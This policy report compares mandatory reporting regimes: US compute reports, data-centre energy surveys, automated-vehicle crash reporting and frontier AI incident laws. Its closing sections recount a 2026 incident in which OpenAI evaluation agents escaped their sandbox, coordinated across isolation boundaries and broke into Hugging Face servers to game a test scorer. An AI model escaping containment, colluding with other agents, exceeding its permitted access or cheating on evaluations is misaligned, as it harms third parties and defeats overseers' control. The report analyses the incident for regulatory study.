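Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected their work from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

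The main training threshold is ten times the EU's and about 16 times the compute of the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model. The cluster threshold corresponds to

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100 chips,

which would draw about 84 megawatts (MW) at 700 watts each and a PUE of 1.2. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the two thresholds fit together fairly well. But the order didn't name a number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit format usual for training, so an owner could reach the threshold with 50,000 chips or 100,000 depending on which it used.

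The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful AI systems. The reports went only to the government, and neither the number of companies that responded nor a summary of their answers appears to be public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its proposed thresholds, so even full compliance would have produced very few reports.

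In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent version. Companies would notify it every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. BIS kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds but raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if 15 companies had to report.

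### A wartime law and a change of president

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to secure military supplies. Critics, including many Republicans, argued that Biden was stretching it to monitor commercial software without asking Congress. Supporters could reply that the Act expressly lets the government collect information from industry, that BIS had long used it to survey defence suppliers, and that developers did not need permission to train a model. That defence is stronger for the first survey than for the proposed rule, because a quarterly reporting duty with no end date looks much more like regulation. No court settled the question before Biden's order ended.

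Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. The BIS proposal never became a binding rule. If BIS had finalised it before the revocation, repealing it would normally have required a new notice and public comment period, although Congress could have overturned it faster.

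Outside estimates suggest that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The order therefore lapsed at about the time models began to exceed its main training threshold, though BIS may already have received reports on planned runs. California and New York now use the same threshold to define frontier developers in their incident laws.

### The energy statisticians try again

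The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the Department of Energy, had previously tried to survey data centres as part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) reports that only 26 per cent of the 50 data centres in the pilot responded. EIA concluded that it needed a good list of sites and the industry's cooperation, both of which it lacked.

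In 2024 the EIA used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are also data centres. It stopped after crypto-mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, according to CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. The EIA had the legal power to conduct the survey but had skipped the usual public comment.

This time the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began with voluntary pilots. In March 2026 it identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It asked each company for the energy use of at least one site, using a web survey in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews around the capital. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, servers and cooling.

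On the day the pilots began, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked EIA to make reporting compulsory. In their letter, published by Warren's office (2026), they asked for data on hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices data centres pay, and separate figures for AI servers and general cloud computing. They also wanted the data made public. They pointed out that a 1974 law already requires businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" to give EIA the information it prescribes.

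EIA (2026) replied on 9 April that the pilots had to be voluntary because they ran under a general clearance for testing questionnaires. A second round would cover at least three more states, and EIA expected to finish both rounds by the end of September. It then planned to develop a mandatory national survey. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office said this was the first time EIA had announced such a plan. The pilots' response rate and results do not appear to be public.

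EIA published its proposal for the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives the details:

| Item | Proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Who reports | Data centres with at least 1 MW of computing capacity |
| Expected respondents | 1,400 |
| Frequency | Once a year, for the previous year |
| Burden | About 8.7 hours per response |
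| Publication | National statistics only |
| Comments close | 26 January 2027 |
| First survey | 2027 |

The notice doesn't say whether answering will be compulsory, despite EIA's commitment in April. That may be only because the notice is short, but whether answering is compulsory could greatly affect the results. If only 26 per cent of the 1,400 respondents replied, EIA would have 364 answers. Suppose those sites draw an average of 10 MW each, while the sites that don't reply average 30 MW. Scaling up from the replies would give a national total of 14 GW, when the real total would be nearly 35 GW.

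EIA's proposal also differs from the senators' request on confidentiality. EIA plans to collect the answers under a 2018 statistical confidentiality law that lets it use them only for statistics. The senators wanted the figures partly to check whether seven technology companies were keeping a pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. A national total can't show whether any one company has kept the pledge, and EIA couldn't give a company's answers to a regulator checking compliance.

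### Why Texas data centres answered

In Texas, companies have responded quickly when something they want depends on it. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that less than a third of companies replied to an earlier state survey of water use. Then in August, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large new data centres until the state had audited them.

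The audit had more than 250 questions, on subjects from cooling to ownership, and went to 461 projects seeking at least 25 MW from the grid. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, promised to keep individual answers confidential. By early December, 95 per cent of the projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

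The two surveys covered different groups, so the increase can't be attributed to the governor's order alone. Still, a developer waiting for a grid connection had far more to lose by ignoring the audit than a company had by ignoring questions about its water use. EIA has no comparable leverage because it doesn't decide who gets power.

ERCOT then asked the projects for permission to publish their individual answers. Nearly all of the developers had been willing to give the authorities this information, but by 3 December only six projects, or between 1 and 2 per cent, had indicated that they would be open to publication.

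### A new law on electricity sales

While EIA was preparing its survey, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which mainly concerns permits for energy projects but also provides another way to get some of the same data. Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, according to The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) and CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*.

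Utilities already report their electricity sales to EIA each year on Form 861. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* notes that such surveys generally divide customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport. Under BAAJA, utilities must report sales to data centres separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which describes the bill before the Senate passed it, says a site counts as a data centre only if computing equipment is its main purpose. Sales to a server room in a bank's head office would therefore still be reported as commercial.

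Asking utilities for their electricity sales to data centres should achieve much better coverage than a survey of operators. EIA knows who the utilities are, and they already file reports with it and bill their customers from meter readings. However, the figures will miss electricity that a data centre generates itself. If a campus uses 3 TWh a year and its own gas turbines supply 1 TWh, the utility will report 2 TWh. Sales data also will not distinguish AI from other computing or show how efficiently a site uses its power.

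Even so, the new figures should replace some very rough estimates. A Harvard-led study described by Grist located 403 of the largest American data centres and estimated that they use about 82 TWh a year. The sites it found in Virginia used about 15 per cent of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's biggest utility, estimates that data centres bought 28 per cent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two percentages cover different areas and kinds of site, but they show how much an outside count may leave out.

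### From a voluntary bill to a compulsory one

Several members of Congress want more than EIA has proposed. Their measures are bills, and none of them binds anyone. Senator Edward Markey's Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024 asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to develop a voluntary reporting system. In June 2026 Markey introduced a compulsory version in the Senate, while Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced one in the House. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) compares the old and new texts:

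| | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Any organisation that chose to take part | AI data centres above 50 MW, or connected groups of them |
| Reports | Voluntary, under a system NIST would develop | Yearly, to EPA |
| Penalties | None | Possible if a report is six months late, but no amount stated |
| Publication | No company had to disclose anything | EPA posts the reports |
| Confidentiality | Companies could stay silent | Confidential commercial information withheld |
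| EPA impact study | Within two years | Within one year |

The bill's 50 MW threshold is below the roughly 84 MW that the cluster in Biden's order would draw, so the bill would also cover somewhat smaller AI sites. Counting connected facilities together makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a campus into smaller units. A company could still build several separate 45 MW sites, much as American power companies shifted emissions to plants below the reporting threshold.

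Operators would have to report on the "full range of environmental impacts", but NIST would still have to convene a group to develop ways of measuring them. Until the group finished, the reports might be no easier to compare than the figures companies already publish. Operators could also withhold much of the detail under the exemption for confidential commercial information, as the European experience suggests, although the American bill would make publication the default. EPA would get no extra money for the work, and it is trying to end most of its greenhouse gas reporting program.

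The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in late October 2026, would give the job to EIA instead. Operators would have to disclose their ownership, their energy and water use, supply costs that could end up on other customers' bills, and whether they had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power* that fines for missing, incomplete or misleading reports could reach $1 million a day. A company that failed to report for a year could therefore be fined up to $365 million.

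All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Broadband Breakfast expects active discussion of compulsory reporting in the House, which Democrats will control. Barragán sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the House version.

### Security, competition and duplicate forms

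ERCOT's Chad Seely thinks developers may be reluctant to publish partly because they are concerned about revealing their exact locations, so ERCOT has offered to publish only the county. Security is a better reason to withhold details of backup power than to withhold the location of a warehouse-sized building, which the Harvard-led researchers could identify from outside. If few more developers agree to county-only publication, location was probably not their main objection.

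The concern that disclosure would help competitors is harder to dismiss. Companies regard the details of their electricity use as proprietary, according to the Berkeley researchers. Ed Hirs of the University of Houston told Texas Public Radio that developers may accept questions on energy and water but resent those on finances and ownership. He also thinks the audit could deter some from building in Texas. A narrower form would address part of this objection. EIA's proposed form would take about a day to complete, and competitors could learn very little from the national totals.

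Companies can also complain about duplicate reporting. A large AI site in Texas could soon have to answer both EIA's survey and the state audit, and the Environmental Impacts Act would add a third report because it leaves state rules in place. One shared form would save operators some work without requiring a decision on whether federal law should override state law.

The fullest case for mandatory reporting comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy. In *Information Is Power*, Maksimov compares the present with the 1973 oil embargo, when the government relied on voluntary figures from energy companies and couldn't say how bad the shortage was. Congress responded by creating the institutions that became the Energy Information Administration (EIA).

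Maksimov's strongest evidence concerns the power grid. In Virginia, voltage fluctuations once caused 60 data centres to disconnect and switch to their own generators, and operators had to cut power station output quickly to avoid wider outages. Such events have removed about 1,500 MW of demand. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about these loads and urged grid companies to collect detailed information on them.

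Planners need to know how a site reacts within seconds, so an annual survey wouldn't have prevented the Virginia incident. Maksimov therefore proposes that EIA run a compulsory survey that separates training from inference, and that NERC apply its standards to large data centres, which would then have to supply technical models and real-time consumption data. The second proposal has begun to advance. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), says that NERC has submitted standards for computing loads of 50 MW or more to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

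Maksimov's position on publication is closer to the industry's than to Warren and Hawley's, since EIA could anonymise and aggregate the answers before releasing them. Aggregated data would satisfy forecasters but would be of little use to a town that wants to know how much power a nearby data centre consumes.

### How easily each duty can end

Maksimov's main worry about EIA's promise is that a new administrator or a smaller budget could end it. The 1974 law says that companies must supply what the administrator prescribes, but it doesn't make the administrator prescribe a data centre survey. Here is how the federal duties compare:

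| Duty | Legal basis | Who could end it | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute reports | Executive order under a 1950 law | The president alone | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Form EIA-872 | EIA's general powers under a 1974 law | EIA, or the White House budget office by refusing approval | Proposed |
| Utilities' sales to data centres | BAAJA, a specific instruction from Congress | Congress | Signed on 3 December |

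The executive order took effect the fastest. Commerce was demanding reports within about three months, whereas EIA will need at least nine months to get from its first pilots to a national survey. But the order depended on a president's support, and its reports had no public readers who would object to losing them. EIA's survey also depends on the White House, whose budget office must approve the form and can do so for at most three years at a time. Even a successful survey will therefore need renewed approval under whoever is president then.

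BAAJA is the hardest of the three to undo. It passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33, with support from both parties, and it adds a category to a form that utilities already fill in. EIA still has to revise the form, and nobody has yet reported a figure on it. The law covers much less than Biden's order did. It will show how much electricity utilities sell to data centres, but not who is training a very large model or where.

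## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Since 2021, companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States have had to report crashes to the federal government, which publishes the reports. Few other mandatory reporting rules for AI incidents have produced several years of public data. The reports have helped officials find faults in particular vehicles, but they are a poor basis for judging which company's vehicles are safest.

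The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, ordered named companies to report crashes. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on an existing vehicle safety law that lets the agency require anyone to file reports. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation in early 2025 that the Trump administration would repeal the order. The order survived the change of president, unlike Biden's compute reporting requirement.

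### Who must report, and when

The order first went to 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). In May 2026 it named 106. Because the order names them, NHTSA knows exactly which companies must report, which the EU didn't know for its data centres. But NHTSA can't know how many crashes go unreported.

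The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, though a prototype may still have a safety driver on board. "Level 2" driver assistance controls both steering and speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. A crash counts only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. These are the deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

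| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

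The five-day reporting period starts when a company receives notice of the crash, whether from the car itself, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even unverified allegations. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, introduced an online portal. The second took effect in May 2023 and extended the order past its original expiry in June 2024. It left the definitions of "crash" and "notice" essentially unchanged, along with a one-day deadline for some reports.

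The third amendment, in force since June 2025, cut the reporting requirements the most. It replaced the one-day deadline with five days and added the $1,000 threshold. Companies no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, and usually only one company has to report each crash. The order now runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

### Thousands of public reports

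By July 2024 the raw data contained 2,703 rows, according to *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025). NHTSA wrote in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it had reviewed thousands of reports since 2021. It expected about 9,600 a year from then on: 3,704 on driver assistance, 5,425 on automated driving systems and 445 updates.

NHTSA posts the reports as spreadsheets every month. Each row lists the company, the vehicle model, the month, the road conditions and what the vehicle collided with. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. In the EU's data centre database, by contrast, information is confidential by default.

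Companies must report minor crashes as well as serious ones, so the data also include many events that would never reach a database built from press reports. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* describes a minor crash in which a Tesla robotaxi drove into a water-filled pothole at up to 5 miles per hour.

### Why more reports can mean fewer crashes

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that researchers can't calculate crash rates from the order's data alone.

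Companies also differ in how likely they are to learn about a crash. A robotaxi operator's vehicles have many sensors and send data back almost immediately. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some manufacturers hear about a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data collection may file more reports simply because it knows about more crashes.

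In an example that combines both problems, companies A and B detect all their crashes, while company C relies on complaints and learns of only a quarter of its crashes.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven | 40 million | 2 million | 40 million |
| Actual crashes | 200 | 30 | 400 |
| Reports | 200 | 30 | 100 |
| Reports per million miles | 5 | 15 | 2.5 |
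| Actual crashes per million miles | 5 | 15 | 10 |

Company A files the most crash reports but has the lowest crash rate, while Company B files the fewest and has the highest. Dividing reports by miles driven corrects the comparison between A and B. But it makes Company C look safest, even though C's vehicles crash twice as often as A's, because dividing by miles can't correct for crashes that C never learns about.

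In February 2026, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reported Tesla's crash count without mileage. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* adds an estimate by the news site Electrek that the robotaxis had covered about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. The estimate for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was one crash every 98,000 miles over 127 million miles. That implies about 1,300 Waymo crashes, more than 90 times Tesla's count, but a lower rate per mile.

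Fourteen crashes is also a small number. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had about eight crashes on average in 800,000 miles, and chance alone would produce 14 or more about one time in 25.

Crash counts can also mislead about trends. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo's reported crashes in California nearly doubled, from 304 in 2024 to more than 590 in 2025. But its reports per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The 2025 amendment probably explains part of that fall, because it was designed to exclude many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary one.

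### Duplicates, scrapes and missing narratives

One crash can produce several rows in the data, because companies file updates and because two companies may hold different information about the crash. NHTSA assigns an identifier to help readers match these rows, but the identifier may be missing or wrong if a company misreports a field such as the vehicle identification number.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had to discard most of the records when it compared automated vehicles with human drivers. IIHS (2026) first excluded a quarter of the unique records because the event wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78 per cent of the rest because they were less severe than the crashes people typically report to the police. Together, these exclusions would leave only 165 of every 1,000 records.

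These choices affect the rates that researchers publish. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) kept only the latest version of each Waymo report, and only reports that confirmed the system was on. It found 4.8 to 6.3 reports per million miles in four cities, while Electrek's estimate implies roughly ten. Differences in the periods covered probably explain some of the gap.

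The written narrative can help readers judge who or what caused a crash, but companies may ask NHTSA to withhold it. Dagens reports that Tesla was the only robotaxi company to do so consistently. Some of Tesla's narratives became public in May 2026 and suggested that remote human operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator drove over a kerb and into a metal fence. Without the narrative, a reader would reasonably have blamed the software. Tesla has since withheld the narratives of four crashes involving its Cybercab test vehicles, one of them at 53 miles per hour.

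### Investigations, recalls and safety studies

NHTSA can use the reports to look for defects without knowing any company's mileage. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, a developer of automated driving systems, after identifying 16 crashes in Texas. In several of them, vehicles changed lanes into the path of others or failed to slow for stopped traffic. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* says that Avride defended itself by pointing to a steady fall in incidents per mile. But a falling rate doesn't rule out a fault, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update software that could make them change lanes without yielding.

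Comparing safety requires mileage, which researchers have obtained in two ways. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined the order's crash reports for Waymo and its then rival Cruise with the mileage both companies had to report to California's utilities commission. The study therefore didn't depend on voluntary disclosure, but it covered only San Francisco.

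A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and others at Waymo relied on the company's own mileage data to compare crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that public incident databases couldn't support such a comparison, but that Waymo had an interest in the result. It calls for companies to explain their methods and for outsiders to replicate the findings where possible. The insurance-pricing study also used mileage that Waymo had chosen to publish.

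More recent Waymo figures, reported by the Los Angeles Times, show no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, compared with 11 serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance. If that benchmark is right, cars only as safe as human drivers would have such a record by chance about once in 60,000 times. But the benchmark is Waymo's own, and the result applies only to the places and mild weather in which its cars operate.

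Voluntarily reported mileage also has to cover the same driving as the crash reports. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. That figure excludes miles with a safety monitor on board, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, whereas the federal data include crashes with one. Dividing Tesla's 43 robotaxi reports by 3.11 million miles would therefore overstate its crash rate. The miles are also too few to reveal much about serious injuries. At the human rate Waymo uses for Los Angeles, the expected number of serious-injury crashes over that distance is only 0.5.

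### Carmakers want less data and insurers want more

Manufacturers accept the idea of reporting but dislike much of the order. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, declared strong support for greater transparency before NHTSA first released the data in 2022 (*NHTSA Standing General Order Crash Data*). By 2026 it objected to continuing the order in its current form, arguing that data without context or mileage are of limited use and don't support valid comparisons (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026). The headlines about Tesla's 14 crashes show why companies might worry about how the public interprets the data.

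The association also says that NHTSA underestimates the work involved. NHTSA estimates two hours per report, or about 7,400 hours a year for new Level 2 reports, but carmakers must also check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. Between 2018 and 2022, they filed about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year with NHTSA under an older rule. At half an hour each, checking that many would add 9,000 hours a year. But many of those claims have nothing to do with driver assistance, and carmakers already had to process them for the older rule.

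The association asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 reporting, exempt minor damage and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in the EU. It didn't ask NHTSA to collect mileage, although that would address its own complaint about missing context. IIHS asked for monthly mileage by location for whole fleets and a ban on withholding entire narratives.

NHTSA's 2025 amendment had already given manufacturers some of what they wanted. The agency estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. In May 2026 it rejected most of the further changes proposed by either side. It kept Level 2 reporting because those reports had informed numerous investigations, and it kept the 30-second window to allow for confusion when control passes between the system and the driver.

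NHTSA also refused to require mileage in the reports. It describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism", not a way to score companies against each other, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but NHTSA publishes the data, so people will compare companies anyway. Robotaxi operators already report mileage in California, so reporting it to NHTSA would take them little extra work. It would be harder for carmakers whose customers' vehicles don't record when driver assistance is on.

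### What AI incident reports would need

An AI developer's count of incidents has the same weaknesses. The number of requests would be a poor substitute for mileage at a company whose customers run long agentic sessions, because each session gives the system many more chances to cause damage than a short chat does. Hours of work by AI agents might be a better measure there. Lin and colleagues add that the conditions of use must match too, much as a crash rate from slow city streets doesn't apply to motorways.

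AI developers may differ even more than carmakers in their ability to detect incidents. A company that runs its model on its own servers can search its logs for signs of misuse or malfunction. A company that releases its model's weights often can't see what users do with the model and has to rely on complaints and news stories, as a maker of cars without telemetry does.

A rule could therefore require a minimum level of logging and monitoring for models that developers run themselves. For other models, each report could state how the developer learned of the incident. NHTSA's form already has a field for this, so readers can separate crashes that a vehicle reported automatically from those the company learned of through a complaint. Regulators could also compare only severe incidents, which are harder to miss, although there might be too few of them to distinguish between companies. If developers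 consider their request volumes commercially sensitive, a regulator could collect them confidentially and publish only the incident rates.

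## Safety incident reports from frontier AI developers

California's SB 53, the first American law to require incident reports from developers of the largest AI models, covers most events only if they have caused serious harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and a state official said that SB 53 didn't require a report. The threshold is much lower for robotaxi companies in the United States, which must report a crash even if it does only slightly more than $1,000 of damage.

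### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore passes the threshold. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

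Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Incident | Must harm have occurred? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

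A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The deception category excludes deceptive behaviour during tests designed to elicit it.

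Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A developer that learns someone has stolen its model's weights and is about to use them in an attack therefore has no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone until the theft has caused injury or death.

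The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary for the governor and legislature that anonymises and aggregates the incidents. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because so few companies train models of this size that readers could guess which one was behind an unusual incident.

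Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report its incidents but faces no civil penalty under the law if it doesn't.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which it describes as the first American law to require outside safety auditors. The EU's incident-reporting duty comes from the AI Act and covers models that pose systemic risk.

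| Law | In force | Incident reports | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duty to California's | Annual audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay", which the Code of Practice sets at 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |

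New York's legislature first passed a much broader definition of a safety incident than the one in California's SB 53. It included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the definition close to California's, so New York's main advance on SB 53 is faster reporting.

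The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Harm must therefore have occurred, but it can be far smaller than under SB 53. For example, property damage must be serious but does not have to reach a billion dollars.

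The Code's safety and security chapter gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to an outside system, even if no one is injured.

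### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attempting cyberattacks and had confined the agents to an environment without direct internet access. Many agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in software they used to install packages. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

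The public learned about it in stages:

| Date | Who disclosed | What they disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | A break-in by autonomous agents of unknown origin |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | How the agents had worked together and why |

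Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also records a report to law enforcement. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team discovered the unusual activity, and that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and begun containing the damage when the two companies made contact. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted. Both accounts could be true. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, like the one for crash reports, gives more time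 to a developer that monitors its agents poorly.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported much that OpenAI's first announcement had left out. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

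OpenAI had said that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. This explanation would be more useful to a developer trying to prevent a repeat than the fact that a break-in occurred.

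The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's handling of the break-in. They also wrote that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

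### Did OpenAI have to report it?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. This is fairly clear for three of the four categories. Loss of control and access to model weights qualify only if they lead to death or injury, and nobody is known to have died or been injured. An autonomous cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but nothing public suggests losses near $1 billion.

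The deception category is much less clear, and some accounts of SB 53 omit it. KQED wrote that only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm count. It also wrote that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking of the software it had given the agents as targets.

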